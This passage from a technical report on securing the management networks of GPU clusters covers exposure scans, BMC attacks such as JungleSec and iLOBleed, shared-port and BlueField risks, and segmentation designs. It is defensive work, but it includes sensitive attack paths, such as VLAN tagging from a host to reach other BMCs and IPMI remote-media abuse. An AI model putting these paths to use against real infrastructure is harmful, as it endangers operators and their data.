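Published figures from these scans vary. At DEF CON, a few days after Black Hat, Moore showed the share of devices open to "trivial exploitation" rising from 8 to 21 percent on the internet and from 12 to 30 percent on internal networks. His definition was broader than the table's, covering default and weak passwords as well as login bypasses and remote code execution. That would explain why both starting figures are higher than the table's 2.0 and 8.3 percent.

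A broader definition can't explain why the final public figure is lower, at 21 percent instead of 22.9, because on the same devices it could only raise the share. The population was probably different, since the DEF CON slides list the public sources as Shodan and a scan of the IPv4 address space for IPMI. The Black Hat table is more useful for comparisons because it gives the number of devices behind each percentage.

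The Black Hat slides alone contain two sets of public hosts, one of 126,151 and one of 125,430. The smaller set has more hosts that answer IPMI (50,945 against 40,634), so it can't be the larger set with a few hosts removed. runZero reruns its detection rules on stored scan results, so a rule change may explain the difference. The DEF CON slides show one faulty rule update that would have cut the count of devices with default SNMP credentials from 11,761 to 2,614.

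News reports give other figures. TechSpot reports more than 86,000 public BMCs, 54 percent of them with a critical flaw, and 126,761 internal BMCs, nearly 29 percent of them with a critical flaw. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* gives 86,000 public and 120,000 internal. These figures may be preliminary, since TechSpot quotes an email that Moore sent before the talk.

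The number of public devices that return a password-derived code shows how much the choice of population matters:

| Source | Population | Return a code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 6 May 2026 | 36,872 addresses that answered IPMI | 24,650 | 66.9% |
| Moore, Black Hat, IPMI results | 40,634 hosts that answered IPMI | 24,129 | 59.4% |
| Moore, Black Hat, comparison table | 125,430 devices of all kinds, with decoys | 23,288 | 18.6% |
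| TechSpot | More than 86,000 BMCs | Up to 75,000 | About 87% |

The first three rows agree on the count and differ mainly in the denominator. TechSpot's 75,000 is almost certainly too high for the public internet, because even the higher of Moore's two counts includes only 50,945 public hosts that answer IPMI at all.

### What the scans leave unknown

None of these figures shows how many of the exposed devices belong to AI clusters. Lava did not estimate the share, and it is seldom possible to tell from a BMC what its server is used for. runZero tried to match 87,735 BMCs to the servers they manage and succeeded for 2,758, about 3 percent. A match gives only the server's address, which doesn't show whether the server contains GPUs. The two boards that Lava tested at a GPU provider are too few to show how common the mistake is.

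The internal sample is also hard to generalise from. Moore's slides describe it only as an anonymised sample of corporate inventories. runZero sells software that finds and lists the devices on a network, so the sample probably comes from organisations that use it. They may be more careful than average, or they may have bought the software because they had lost track of their equipment. All but 18 of the 130,448 devices are BMCs, so the sample can't give useful rates for console servers and PDUs inside companies.

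The internal sample also doesn't measure isolation, because an inventory scanner may have deliberate access to a well-protected management network and would list every BMC there. The 29.2 percent is therefore the share of BMCs that an attacker could exploit after reaching them. It doesn't show how many an ordinary office computer could reach, which is what an operator planning a separate network would most like to know.

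### Ransomware and a hidden implant

Attacks are much less well documented than exposure. According to Moore, attackers first used these flaws to gain access in 2017 and 2018. He lists CVE-2017-12542, a login bypass in HPE's iLO 4, as the most exploited iLO flaw. He also lists the JungleSec ransomware of 2018 as a case where attackers got in through management controllers.

iTnews' *HPE servers targeted by ransomware criminals* describes how one such campaign worked. The attackers guessed the administrator's password over IPMI and attached a disk image from a distance. They could then run commands on the server, including commands to encrypt or erase its files. Apart from the password guessing, this is how an administrator would reinstall a broken machine, so the attackers needed no flaw in the server's operating system.

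In 2021 Amnpardaz, an Iranian security company, found an implant in the firmware of HPE's iLO 4 and named it iLOBleed. It had been in use since about 2020, survived reinstallation of the host's operating system and could wipe the host's disks on command. When an administrator tried to upgrade the firmware, the implant faked the upgrade and remained in place. A BMC reports its own firmware version, so after a suspected break-in, the version number on its web page is not evidence that the firmware is clean.

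### The AMI flaw on CISA's list

Attackers were exploiting CVE-2024-54085, a Redfish flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, while some manufacturers still had no patch. An attacker could gain access without logging in by forging part of a web request that the firmware trusted. The flaw received a severity score of 10 out of 10.

BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software* describes a flaw that could let an attacker restart a server endlessly or damage its hardware with excess voltage. Eclypsium found more than 1,000 potentially exposed servers through Shodan. That is far fewer than the 83,659 public BMCs in runZero's scan, but attackers could exploit the flaw just as well on internal networks.

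On 25 June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that the agency has evidence attackers have used. Moore notes that it was the first BMC flaw on the list, twelve years after the first US government alert about IPMI. An entry confirms that attacks have happened but doesn't include the number of victims or what the attackers did.

The catalogue is also incomplete. JungleSec and iLOBleed both came years before its first BMC entry, so operators shouldn't assume attackers haven't used a BMC flaw just because CISA hasn't listed it.

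### Later cases

During its 2026 research, Lava found a public iLO 4 login page with a ransom note in the panel meant for security notices. The note claimed that the server's data was encrypted and demanded 0.3 bitcoin through a disposable email address. Whoever left the note could evidently change the BMC's settings. No one has confirmed that the data was encrypted, and the break-in could have happened years before Lava saw the page.

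According to Techzine, Lava believes the note shows that attackers target management systems, but doesn't prove large-scale exploitation. Lava sent its findings to HPE and received only an automated acknowledgement.

Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*, says attackers are already using weakly protected BMCs to get into data centres. That may well be true, given the earlier cases, but Lava's scan can't establish it, because the researchers measured only which devices answered and which passwords matched. Evidence of current attacks would have to come from logs or investigations of particular break-ins.

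Evidence of attacks through BMCs is hard to collect. Plumb quotes Michael Katchinskiy, Lava's head of security research, as saying that BMCs often get far less monitoring than the systems they manage. Victims have probably missed some of these attacks or blamed them on another cause.

On 22 November 2026, 0dayNews reported that attackers had used a flaw in GL.iNet's cloud service to infect routers and KVMs. A network KVM plugs into a computer's video and USB ports and gives remote control of its screen and keyboard, much as a BMC does. A device that connects out to its manufacturer's cloud can be at risk even if it has no public address and so would not appear in an internet scan.

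### Has anyone attacked a GPU cluster this way?

No known public report describes an attacker breaking into a GPU cluster through its management interfaces. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because monitoring is poor and providers don't always disclose break-ins.

The closest thing is a demonstration by the researcher Bill Demirkapi. For his DEF CON 33 talk, *Metal-as-a-Disservice*, he rented GPU servers from bare-metal cloud providers that specialise in machine learning. He showed how a customer could take over a machine's BMC and leave hidden code that survived a reinstallation of the operating system. He also showed a way to run code on other customers' servers by abusing the unencrypted traffic that providers use to install them over the network.

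Neither Lava's scan nor runZero's public scan would reveal this kind of weakness, because the attack starts inside the provider's network.

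## Which port should each device use to join the management network?

Whether anyone can attack a BMC over the network depends first on which port carries its traffic. Almost every device is safest using a port that carries only management traffic and is cabled to the management network. Every device in a GB300 rack has a dedicated management interface, but having one isn't enough, because many servers and some DPUs can also send management traffic through a port meant for something else, and some do so by default.

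### Dedicated and shared ports on servers

A dedicated management port connects only to the BMC. The server's ordinary traffic uses other sockets, so the BMC and the host each have their own cable, switch port and access list. A shared port carries both kinds of traffic through one socket on the server's network card, so, as Moore notes, the BMC and the host share one cable, one switch port and one access list.

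The board's designer decides which network ports a server has. The AST2500, a common BMC chip, supports both dedicated and shared management ports, and its maker's diagram marks the dedicated connection as optional.

Shared ports work through NC-SI (Network Controller Sideband Interface), an internal link between the BMC and the network card. DMTF, the industry association that publishes the standard, describes a typical startup:

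1. The BMC looks for network cards on the link and asks each one what it supports.
2. It gives the card a MAC address (the hardware address that identifies a device on a local network) for its own traffic, separate from the host's.
3. It sets filters for broadcasts, multicasts and packets that carry a VLAN tag.
4. It enables the connection. The card then passes incoming packets that match the filters to the BMC, and sends the BMC's own packets out through the same socket.

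The BMC appears on the network as a separate computer sharing the host's cable. The standard keeps the BMC's link separate from the host's side of the card, so the connection doesn't appear among the host's network interfaces. The host's firewall doesn't protect the BMC, because the card delivers the BMC's packets without involving the host's operating system.

The card's filters sort packets by hardware address and VLAN but don't check who sent them, so they can't replace a firewall. Only the access list on the switch port restricts who can reach the BMC, and that list was written for the server. If it allows HTTPS to a service on the host, it may also let people open the BMC's login page, unless the rule applies only to the host's address.

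Many servers have a third setting, failover, in which the BMC uses the dedicated port if that port has a working link and the shared port otherwise.

| | Dedicated | Shared | Failover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cables for one host connection and the BMC | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Where the BMC appears | Management network | The server's network | Management network, or the server's network if the management link is down |
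| Access list that applies | Written for the BMC | Written for the server | Either |
| If the server's switch fails | BMC still reachable | BMC unreachable | BMC still reachable |
| If the management switch fails | BMC unreachable | BMC still reachable | BMC reachable through the server's network |

Failover keeps the BMC reachable if either port fails, but an unplugged cable can also move the BMC to another network without anyone intending it.

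### How a BMC ends up on the wrong network

Supermicro (2014) listed failover and DHCP (the protocol by which a device requests an address from the network) as its BMCs' default settings. Those defaults may have changed on newer models, but Supermicro still lists shared ports and network failover among its BMC features. With both defaults in place, a BMC can stray like this:

1. A technician installs a new server and connects its production cable first. The management cable is missing, loose or plugged into a switch port that is turned off.
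2. The BMC starts as soon as the server has mains power. It finds no link on the dedicated port and switches to the shared one.
3. It broadcasts a DHCP request through the server's production cable.
4. The DHCP server on that network replies with an address, as it would for any new machine. On an office network, staff computers can then reach the BMC. If the network gives out public addresses and no firewall blocks the traffic, anyone on the internet can.
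5. The BMC accepts logins at its new address, possibly still with its factory password.

The host works normally throughout, so nobody has a reason to investigate. Connecting the management cable later may not fix the problem immediately, because firmware differs in when it rechecks the dedicated port. Supermicro warns that unplugging that cable to take a BMC off the network can instead leave it accessible through the shared port.

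A correctly configured server can later join the wrong network. Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, reports that a settings reset or a checksum error can make a BMC request an address on whatever network its shared port reaches. A checksum error means the stored settings no longer match their check value, so the firmware can't trust them. Replacing a motherboard has a similar effect because the new board arrives with factory settings. Operators should therefore check the port mode after every repair, reset and firmware update.

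A dedicated port prevents the BMC from using the server's cable, but someone can still plug the management cable into the wrong switch. Moore told Kerner that exposure usually happens "because someone messed up and DHCP'd the wrong NIC" (network card). A single crossed cable can make an internal network public, and Moore warns in *Mind the Gap* (2026), a talk about gaps in network separation, that network maps show the intended state and almost never the real one, even when software generates them from device settings.

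### Settings that keep it in place

The most important setting on a server is the port mode, which should be dedicated, with failover off. Supermicro also recommends giving the BMC a static address, or restricting DHCP to a secure range, and configuring the BMC with a list of the addresses that may connect to it.

A static address limits the damage if the mode changes. A BMC that moves to the office network but keeps its management address usually can't be reached from other segments, because routers won't send traffic for the management range there. Someone on the same segment could still reach it by giving their own computer an address in that range. The BMC's list of allowed addresses helps prevent this, but a reset could erase the list along with the other settings.

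For this reason, operators also need controls outside the BMC. Manufacturers record the MAC address of each management port, so an operator can configure the production DHCP servers to refuse requests from those addresses and raise an alert when they receive one. This isn't enough if the BMC uses IPv6, which can let a device form its own address from a router's announcements. Searching the production switches' address tables for BMC MAC addresses is a more general check. It also finds BMCs with static IP addresses, provided they have sent traffic recently.

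An intruder can also change the port mode remotely, using an IPMI command that Moore found on several brands. The command requires an Administrator account on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco BMCs, but only an Operator account on Huawei's. Operator is also the level required to turn a host on or off in 24 of the 25 entries in his survey, so power-control software may well use such an account. Moore generally took these privilege levels from the firmware's command tables, and he notes that a device may enforce different ones.

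On some firmware, anyone with administrator rights on the host can send the same command through an internal channel without a BMC login. Operators should therefore regularly check that each BMC is still in its intended port mode.

### Is a shared port ever worth it?

Shared ports save money and space. A thousand conventional servers with dedicated ports need a thousand extra cables and as many switch ports, which means about 21 more 48-port switches. *Network Topologies*, part of the documentation for Omnia, a tool that builds clusters from Dell servers, recommends a shared layout when network ports are scarce because it needs less cabling, but describes dedicated connections as giving the highest isolation and security.

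According to Supermicro, failover also lets administrators connect to a new server and set it up remotely, whatever the layout of their network.

The saving is smaller in a rack-scale GPU system. In a GB300 rack, only 18 of the 71 management cables connect to the compute trays' BMCs. Even if every tray could share a port, the rack would still need the other 53 cables and its management switches. The choice matters more for the conventional machines around the racks, such as head nodes, login nodes and storage servers.

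One drawback of sharing the host's network port is that the BMC depends on equipment it may be needed to help repair. If the production switch fails or someone misconfigures the switch port, the operator loses access to both the host and the BMC.

The larger drawback is that the host can use the same cable to enter the management network. If operators must use a server's onboard ports for management, Dell Technologies advises them to separate that traffic from the host's with a VLAN. The BMC then adds the management VLAN's tag to every packet it sends, and the switch accepts packets with that tag from the server's port. This keeps other servers' ordinary traffic away from the BMC.

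VLAN tagging on a shared port doesn't reliably keep out the server's own operating system. As Rogers explains in *Network Security*, an administrator on the host can create a network interface that adds the same tag and give it an address in the management range. The switch treats those packets as management traffic because they arrive on the right port with the right tag. The administrator can often get the VLAN number and address range by querying the server's own BMC, then try to connect to every other BMC on the VLAN and exploit the weaknesses described earlier.

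Some network cards or switch settings may block this, and an operator who must use shared ports should test from a host whether theirs do. A shared port is a very poor choice on bare-metal servers, because each customer has administrator rights on the host and could reach the provider's management network without breaking into anything first.

The company's own clusters have a milder version of the problem. In Omnia's shared layout, the BMCs are on the same network segment that is used to install the servers' operating systems. Its hybrid layout also connects head and login nodes to the public network. Ordinary users work on login nodes, so an attacker who gained administrator rights on one could send packets to the compute nodes' BMCs unless something else blocked them.

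### The three-port switch in BlueField cards

NVIDIA's BlueField DPU has a dedicated management socket that two computers on the card can use: the BMC and the main processor, an Arm chip. NVIDIA's *OOB Network 3-Port Switch Control* describes a small Ethernet switch on the card that connects the socket to both.

In one of the switch's two modes, both the BMC and the Arm processor can use the socket. Each then appears on the management network as a separate device, even though they share one cable. A cluster of 64 GB200 racks has 2,304 of these cards. If all of them are in this mode, the management network has 2,304 computers beyond the 5,824 interfaces counted earlier.

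Those extra computers matter because the Arm side handles production traffic. An attacker who takes over its operating system, perhaps through a flaw in the networking software, can send packets directly to the management network.

The other mode lets only the BMC use the socket, and is the better choice when nothing needs to reach the Arm processor that way. It doesn't fully separate the two networks, because the internal path between the Arm processor and the card's BMC stays open. An intruder on the Arm side would have to compromise that BMC first, but could then reach the management network through it.

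An operator may want to leave the out-of-band port open to both the BMC and the Arm processor, because NVIDIA's *BlueField DPU Operations* lists that port as the preferred way to connect to a DPU, with the BMC and its console as the alternative. An operator who closes the port to the Arm processor has to use that console or manage the card in-band. If the cluster's software needs to connect to the Arm processors through the port, the operator should treat each one as a separate device in the access lists and allow it to reach only the servers that manage it.

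Only the card's BMC controls the switch. The IPMI command to change modes works only for someone logged in to the BMC, but an administrator can make the same change over the network through Redfish. Redfish rejects any request that would disconnect the BMC from the socket, so administrators can't lock themselves out. The setting persists through power cycles and switch resets. Redfish can also report the current mode, so a script can check thousands of cards without anyone logging in to each one.

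On some BlueField cards, the BMC can also communicate through the high-speed data ports. NVIDIA's *NC-SI Interface* describes this on a reference platform with an older network chip, the ConnectX-5. When those ports are active, the BMC can get a DHCP address on the data network in addition to its address on the management network. NVIDIA tells operators to put the two connections on different subnets, which keeps the routing clear but doesn't remove the path through the data ports. The GB200 and GB300 racks use the newer BlueField-3, so operators should check whether their version has this path and whether any DPU BMC has an address on the data network.

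NVIDIA's *Guest Tunnel* describes a debugging feature that lets a BlueField card's BMC forward HTTPS or IPMI traffic to the BMC of the server that contains the card. If an access list blocks a computer from the server's BMC but not from the card's, the computer could use the tunnel to get around the block.

An older edition of NVIDIA's *Guest Tunnel* describes the feature as solely for debugging and says it uses ports 8443 (HTTPS) and 8623 (IPMI) on the card's BMC. The tunnel requires the external switch to accept VLAN 200 on the card's management port. An operator who doesn't use the tunnel can block those two ports and leave VLAN 200 off the switch.

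### Network switches

An Ethernet switch usually has a management port, often called mgmt0 or MgmtEth0, that connects to the small computer running the switch's operating system. The production ports connect to separate chips that forward traffic at high speed. The management port therefore keeps working when the production network is overloaded or misconfigured.

However, both kinds of port belong to the same operating system. If they share a routing table, the switch may route packets between the production and management networks. Cisco's *Out of band best practices* (2025) recommends putting all management interfaces in a dedicated VRF to keep the networks separate. An operator also has to make sure the switch accepts administrator logins only through that VRF. Otherwise, people on the production network may still reach the login service through an ordinary port.

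Some switches have no dedicated management port. On these, Cisco suggests always using the last ordinary port for management, so that staff know which one it is. Management traffic on that port goes through the same forwarding chips as production traffic, so only the configuration keeps the two apart, which makes the VRF and access list even more important.

The management switches in a rack need the same care. According to Lenovo, those in its GB300 rack run NVIDIA's Cumulus Linux and accept commands through a command line or Redfish. Administrators should connect to these switches through another switch closer to the core of the management network. Compute trays and power shelves don't need access to the management switches' login service.

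All three management ports on an NVLink switch tray belong on the management network. Operators sometimes protect the BMC's port but forget the two that lead to the switch's operating system. An intruder who gets into the operating system can stop the GPUs' traffic without touching the BMC. NVLink doesn't provide an ordinary network connection for administration, so restricting the management ports to administrators blocks an intruder's usual way into the switch.

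InfiniBand switches should join the management network through their Ethernet management ports, but isolating those ports doesn't protect the switches from someone who controls the subnet manager. This software sets up the InfiniBand network by sending instructions over the InfiniBand links themselves. It assigns addresses and routes and determines which machines may communicate, so its host needs as much protection as the switches.

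### Console servers

A console server's network port belongs on the management network and should never have an address on an office or production network.

Cisco recommends a dedicated console server at each site, with redundant links to the management routers and switches and enough serial ports for every device it manages. When ports are limited, the management network's own routers, switches and firewalls should get them first. Most servers have a BMC that can show their console over the network, but a management switch with a wrong network setting may be reachable only through its serial port. The redundant links matter because a console server that connects only through that switch can't be used to repair it.

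Console servers may also offer more services than staff use. In Moore's slides, the port list for runZero's scanner includes the manufacturers' own setup and discovery protocols for Lantronix, Moxa and Digi devices, which are separate from SSH and the web page. An access list that blocks only a few familiar ports could miss these protocols. Allowing only the services that administrators need is safer.

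### PDUs and power shelves

A PDU joins the network through a built-in controller or a removable management card. Only switched models can turn outlets on and off; metered models just report the power draw. An operator who never needs to cut power remotely can use a metered PDU to remove the risk of someone switching off outlets over the network.

Some manufacturers' PDUs can be chained together to share one network connection and one address. This saves switch ports, but a single login may control the whole chain. Racks often have two PDUs on separate electrical feeds, so that servers stay on if one feed fails. If both PDUs are in the same chain, an intruder or a mistaken command can turn them both off. Chaining each feed's PDUs separately, with different passwords, preserves more of the protection the second feed provides.

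Monitoring software often reads PDUs through SNMP. Versions 1 and 2c control access with a community string, which works like a password but crosses the network unencrypted. Anyone who learns a string with write access may be able to turn outlets on or off. Version 3 supports separate accounts and encryption, so it is the better choice. A monitoring account needs only read access.

Read access can still help an attacker. Moore's team found 11,761 BMCs that accepted a factory community string, and 11,269 of them returned a table of neighbouring devices. BMCs are server controllers, but the same concern applies to PDUs, so a factory string should be replaced even if it allows only read access.

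PDUs should be kept apart from server BMCs, with rules that block traffic between the two groups. Otherwise, an intruder who takes over one BMC could attack the equipment that powers the whole row, and a PDU with weak firmware could give an attacker a way to reach the BMCs. Moore found that firmware from APC, Eaton, Tripp Lite and ServerTech runs on simple embedded systems without the usual Linux programs. The tools an operator uses to inspect or update Linux-based BMCs may not work on these devices, so network controls matter more.

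Separating the PDUs from the BMCs also protects a means of recovery, because cutting power at the outlet may be the only remote way to restart a BMC that has stopped responding. Staff will need the PDUs most when the BMCs are under attack or failing. The people who look after the building's power also need the PDUs' readings, and a separate segment lets them get these without access to the servers.

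Power shelves need similar protection, but an operator can't use them to restart one hung tray because they all feed the same busbar. Few people or programs need the web page and Redfish interface on Lenovo's shelf controller, so the list of addresses allowed to connect can be short. In NVIDIA's racks, the shelves join the same out-of-band network as the BMCs, so an operator who wants to separate them must use VLANs or access lists.

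## Does the management network need its own switches, and how should it be divided?

The management network in a large GPU cluster should have its own switches all the way up to a firewall, rather than share switches with production traffic, because the usual designs already include most of them. The operator also has to divide the management network internally. If it is one open segment, an intruder who takes over any BMC can attack all the others, however well the network is separated from production.

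### Separate switches or shared ones

A physically separate management network has its own switches, inter-switch cables and external connection. With logical separation, management and production traffic share switches and links, and VLANs and VRFs keep the two apart.

Logical separation depends on the settings of every shared switch. Switches connect through trunks, links that carry several VLANs at once, with a tag on each frame to identify its VLAN. If an administrator allows the management VLAN on the wrong trunk, the VLAN extends to a switch where nobody expects it. If someone then assigns a server's port to that VLAN by mistake, the server is connected directly to the BMCs. An administrator might also copy routes between two VRFs so that one monitoring server can reach the BMCs, which would give every other machine on that server's network the same path.

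An intruder who takes over a shared switch can add a port to the management VLAN. Encryption would still protect passwords in transit, but the intruder could connect to every BMC and try to exploit its flaws. A cabling loop that floods a shared switch with traffic, or a crash in the switch's software, can also cut off the production network and the BMCs at the same time.

Separate switches prevent these failures but still leave some ways into the management network. A technician can plug a cable into the wrong switch, and a head node usually connects to both networks. A production switch also has a management port, so an intruder who controls the switch may be able to send packets into the management network through that port.

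NSA's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) calls physical segmentation the most secure design. The guidance covers routers, switches and similar equipment, but its reasoning applies equally to BMCs. Each device should have a dedicated interface on the management network, with strict access lists to guard against misconfiguration. Administrators' workstations should connect only to that network.

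The agency recommends managing critical devices, such as edge firewalls, through a console server, which connects to each device over a serial line. The line carries text instead of network packets, so an intruder who controls a device can't use it to reach other equipment. Production switches can be managed the same way.

The NSA accepts virtual segmentation as a cheaper and less secure alternative, once the network's owner has assessed the vulnerabilities and risks. It sets two main conditions:

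- Management traffic should use strong encryption, because production devices may capture it or it may stray onto the production network.
- The two networks should not share login servers, log servers or other management services.

Operators often overlook the second condition. Suppose one directory server checks passwords for both office computers and BMCs. An intruder who takes over that server from the office side can then log in to the BMCs, even if every VLAN and route is correct. The NSA warns about "pass-the-hash" attacks, in which an intruder steals the stored hash of a password and presents it in place of the password.

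On either kind of network, the agency recommends allowing HTTPS, SSH, two file-transfer protocols that run over SSH, and SNMPv3, and denying everything else, which would include IPMI.

### How much NVIDIA's designs share

Large Ethernet networks usually have two layers. Leaf switches connect to the servers, and spine switches connect the leaves to each other. According to Dell, a management network should be physically separate from both layers. NVIDIA's designs mostly separate only the leaf layer.

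The DGX B300 SuperPOD is a design for up to 576 servers with eight GPUs each. Traffic between GPUs has its own InfiniBand switches, and storage can have its own network too. NVIDIA builds the other networks, including the in-band and out-of-band networks, on "a common physical network". The BMCs connect to 48-port SN2201 switches that serve only the management network, but above those, management traffic crosses the same spine switches as in-band traffic.

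VXLAN and EVPN keep the traffic apart on the spines. VXLAN wraps each frame in an ordinary network packet that carries the number of the frame's logical network, and the leaf switch at the far end unwraps it. The switches use EVPN to share lists of which devices are behind which leaf. VXLAN doesn't encrypt the frames, so an intruder who controlled a spine switch could read any management traffic that the devices hadn't encrypted themselves. If the spines failed, the head nodes would probably also be cut off from most BMCs.

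The wording in these documents can be misleading. NVIDIA says the older DGX H200's management ports are on "their own fabric", but says in the same sentence that logical separation secures them.

NVIDIA's 2026 design for the DGX Rubin NVL8 goes further by adding a pair of spine switches for out-of-band traffic and asking the customer for a dedicated uplink. NVIDIA calls the result "physically and logically isolated", but the same chapter lists the out-of-band network among the VXLAN overlays that share a physical network. The spines are probably separate, because the hardware description is more specific, but an operator should trace the uplinks before relying on that.

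According to NVIDIA's *Configure Cluster Ethernet Networking*, each network has its own physical switches in the GB200 and GB300 designs, which the Rubin design follows. NVIDIA's naming scheme for these clusters also includes a role for out-of-band spine switches.

Other vendors' designs also share equipment between networks. Cisco's August 2026 design for GB300 racks lists out-of-band management as a separate fabric, but connects that fabric's switches to the same spines that carry storage, in-band and customer traffic.

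| Design | Switches the BMCs plug into | Where those switches connect next |
|---|---|---|
| DGX BasePOD, B200 | Management only | In-band switches |
| DGX SuperPOD, B200, 127 servers | Management only | In-band switches |
| DGX SuperPOD, B300 | Management only | Spines shared with in-band traffic |
| DGX SuperPOD, Rubin NVL8 | Management only | Probably separate spines, with their own uplink |
| Cisco, GB300 | Management only | Spines shared with storage, in-band and customer traffic |

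In all five designs, the operator already buys separate switches for the BMCs, so full physical separation needs only a few more devices. For the 127-server cluster, NVIDIA's *Major Components* lists 8 out-of-band switches, with 16 cables running from them to the in-band switches. An operator could instead connect those 16 cables to two additional switches and put a pair of firewalls above them. The cluster already has 80 switches, so these additions should be a small part of its cost. The NSA's warning that physical separation can be expensive applies more to operators who would have to build the whole network from nothing.

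### An example that leaves the filtering to the customer

The DGX BasePOD is NVIDIA's design for smaller clusters. The example in NVIDIA's *Network Deployment* puts all the BMCs in one subnet and one VLAN. The in-band switches route traffic to that VLAN so that the head nodes can control the BMCs.

NVIDIA's newer guide for B200 servers repeats the example and includes the complete switch settings. In those settings, the BMCs are in VLAN 101, and the servers' in-band connections are in VLANs 102 and 103. All three VLANs are in the same VRF, so the switches route freely between them. The only access lists protect the switches themselves and don't filter traffic passing through. Unless the customer adds a filter, any GPU server can send packets to every BMC in the cluster, and so can a user's job on that server if nothing on the server blocks it.

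The switches also use BGP, a protocol that routers use to exchange routes, to announce every connected subnet, including the BMCs' subnet, to the customer's own network. Office computers may then have a path to the BMCs, unless the customer's router rejects the route or a firewall blocks the traffic.

Two other settings in the example need attention. The trunk on the BMC switch allows every VLAN, so a VLAN someone later creates for another purpose could cross it automatically. The switches also get the time from public servers, so their management ports need a path to the internet.

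The same settings put the switches' own management ports and SSH service in a separate VRF, a protection the example doesn't give the BMCs.

These are examples, and NVIDIA tells installers to adapt parts of them to the customer's specification. It also recommends an additional uplink to the customer's out-of-band network. But an operator who copies the settings unchanged still has to:

- allow only the head nodes and other management servers to reach the BMC subnet;
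- stop the switches from announcing that subnet to the office network;
- list the permitted VLANs on each trunk;
- replace the public time servers with an internal one.

The guide has installers check that every out-of-band interface is reachable from the network. They should also confirm that a GPU server can't reach any BMC.

In the H200 version of BasePOD, the BMC switches can connect to a separate management network instead of the in-band switches. Even then, NVIDIA requires the in-band network to have a route to the BMCs, because the head nodes must reach them. A head node with a second network port on the management network, as in the Grace-Blackwell designs, doesn't need that route.

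The larger designs have a similar weakness at the edge. The B300 and Rubin SuperPODs both advertise their in-band and out-of-band routes to the customer's network. If the customer's router puts both sets of routes in one routing table, it can forward traffic between networks that the cluster kept apart. Separate switches inside the cluster don't prevent this, so the management uplink should end at a firewall that blocks traffic by default.

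### Why a flat network is dangerous

A flat management network is a single segment on which every management interface can reach every other. It is easy to build by accident. Dell notes that one of its switches can serve as a management switch with its factory settings, which turn on every port and put them all in VLAN 1. A technician can connect the BMCs, switches and PDUs, see that everything works, and never divide the network.

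A firewall at the edge can't stop an intruder who is already inside from moving between devices in the same VLAN, because the switch passes traffic directly between them without sending it through the firewall. Moore warns that any machine on the same segment can still reach flaws that an attacker can exploit without logging in. *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC*, a 2018 white paper, has a section on lateral movement between BMCs.

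On a flat network of n devices, each device can start a connection to the n − 1 others, which gives n × (n − 1) paths. For 127 server BMCs, that is 127 × 126 = 16,002 paths, and one compromised BMC can attack the other 126. NVIDIA's cable list for the whole 127-server cluster gives 315 devices, including InfiniBand switches, PDUs and management servers but not storage. Putting them all on one segment creates 315 × 314 = 98,910 paths.

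Dividing the network by rack group helps but can leave large segments. NVIDIA's plan for GB300 clusters puts the management interfaces of four racks in one subnet, with room for 510 addresses. Four racks have 250 to 290 of these interfaces, depending on whether the subnet includes the power shelves and management switches. Unless the switches isolate the ports from one another, someone who controls one BMC in the group can attack all the others.

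### Ways to keep BMCs apart

BMCs almost never need to communicate with each other. They need to exchange traffic with head nodes, administrators and a few services, so the switches can block all other traffic. The table compares five arrangements for the 127 servers, assuming four servers to a rack and a router or firewall that blocks traffic between subnets.

| Arrangement | Paths between BMCs | Subnets |
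|---|---|---|
| One flat VLAN | 16,002 | 1 |
| One VLAN per rack | 378 | 32 |
| Port isolation | 0 | 1 |
| One VLAN per device | 0 | 127 |
| One routed link per device | 0 | 127 |

A VLAN per rack is easy to understand and removes almost 98 percent of the paths, but only if the router has rules that block traffic between the VLANs. Without those rules, the router will forward packets between them and every path stays open. Even with the rules, an intruder can still take over a whole rack.

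Port isolation, also called a private VLAN, stops devices on the same subnet from exchanging traffic directly. Each BMC can reach only designated ports, such as the one that leads to the gateway. A Dell switch manual hosted by ManualsLib recommends private VLANs for internet-facing servers, so that an intruder who takes over one server can't attack its neighbours. According to the manual, separate VLANs and subnets can give the same isolation, but a private VLAN needs only one subnet.

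Port isolation does not block every path between BMCs. A BMC can send the gateway a packet addressed to its neighbour, and some routers will forward it back into the same subnet. The gateway needs a rule that drops traffic whose source and destination are both in that subnet.

Some versions of the feature also isolate ports only from others on the same switch. If the 127 BMCs are spread evenly over eight switches, this removes 1,890 of the 16,002 paths, because each BMC can still reach those on the other seven switches. The switches above them also have to isolate the ports leading to the eight lower switches from each other.

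Operators should check that their switches support port isolation. NVIDIA's *Interface Isolation* describes groups of ports that can communicate only with a privileged port. Its commands differ in style from the Cumulus Linux examples for the SN2201, so the instructions may not apply to that switch.

Moore recommends giving each device its own VLAN where the network's layout allows it. All traffic between devices then passes through the router or firewall, which can log and filter it. For 127 servers, this takes 127 subnets of four addresses each, which fit in a block of 512. The method is harder to use in a large cluster because there are only 4,094 usable VLAN numbers, while 64 GB200 racks have 5,824 management interfaces. Switches can reuse numbers if each VLAN stays on one switch, but staff then have to track which device each number refers to on each switch.

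With routed links, each switch port has its own subnet, so broadcasts stop at the port and no management VLAN spans several switches. A BMC with a static address also loses its connection if someone moves its cable to the wrong port, which is safer than letting it join another network unnoticed. The disadvantages are that every switch must support routing and have correct access lists. A missing list on one switch can open a path to its devices.

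Oxide, which builds complete server racks, isolates each server's management processor from the others. According to its design document, each link between a processor and the management gateway should behave like a separate network. Oxide also keeps management traffic off the data network and inside the rack. That is easier for a company that designs both the servers and the switches than for an operator who buys them from several manufacturers.

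Port isolation within each group of devices, with a firewall between groups, is a reasonable choice for most clusters. It blocks the same paths as a VLAN per device but takes much less addressing work. Operators who already generate switch settings automatically may prefer a VLAN per device, because a script can create 127 subnets as easily as one.

None of these methods separates two computers that share a switch port, such as the BMC and Arm processor on an NVIDIA BlueField card, or a server and its BMC on a shared port. Isolation would block the moves from one BMC to the next that Rogers describes, but the Arm processor or the server could still send packets to the gateway and the management servers.

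Some devices need to communicate with their neighbours. In NVIDIA's BasePOD example, two InfiniBand switches run the subnet manager as a pair and share a management address. They probably coordinate over the management network, so isolating them from each other could break failover. An operator should test such pairs and add an exception for each pair that needs one.

### Zones and addresses for 127 servers

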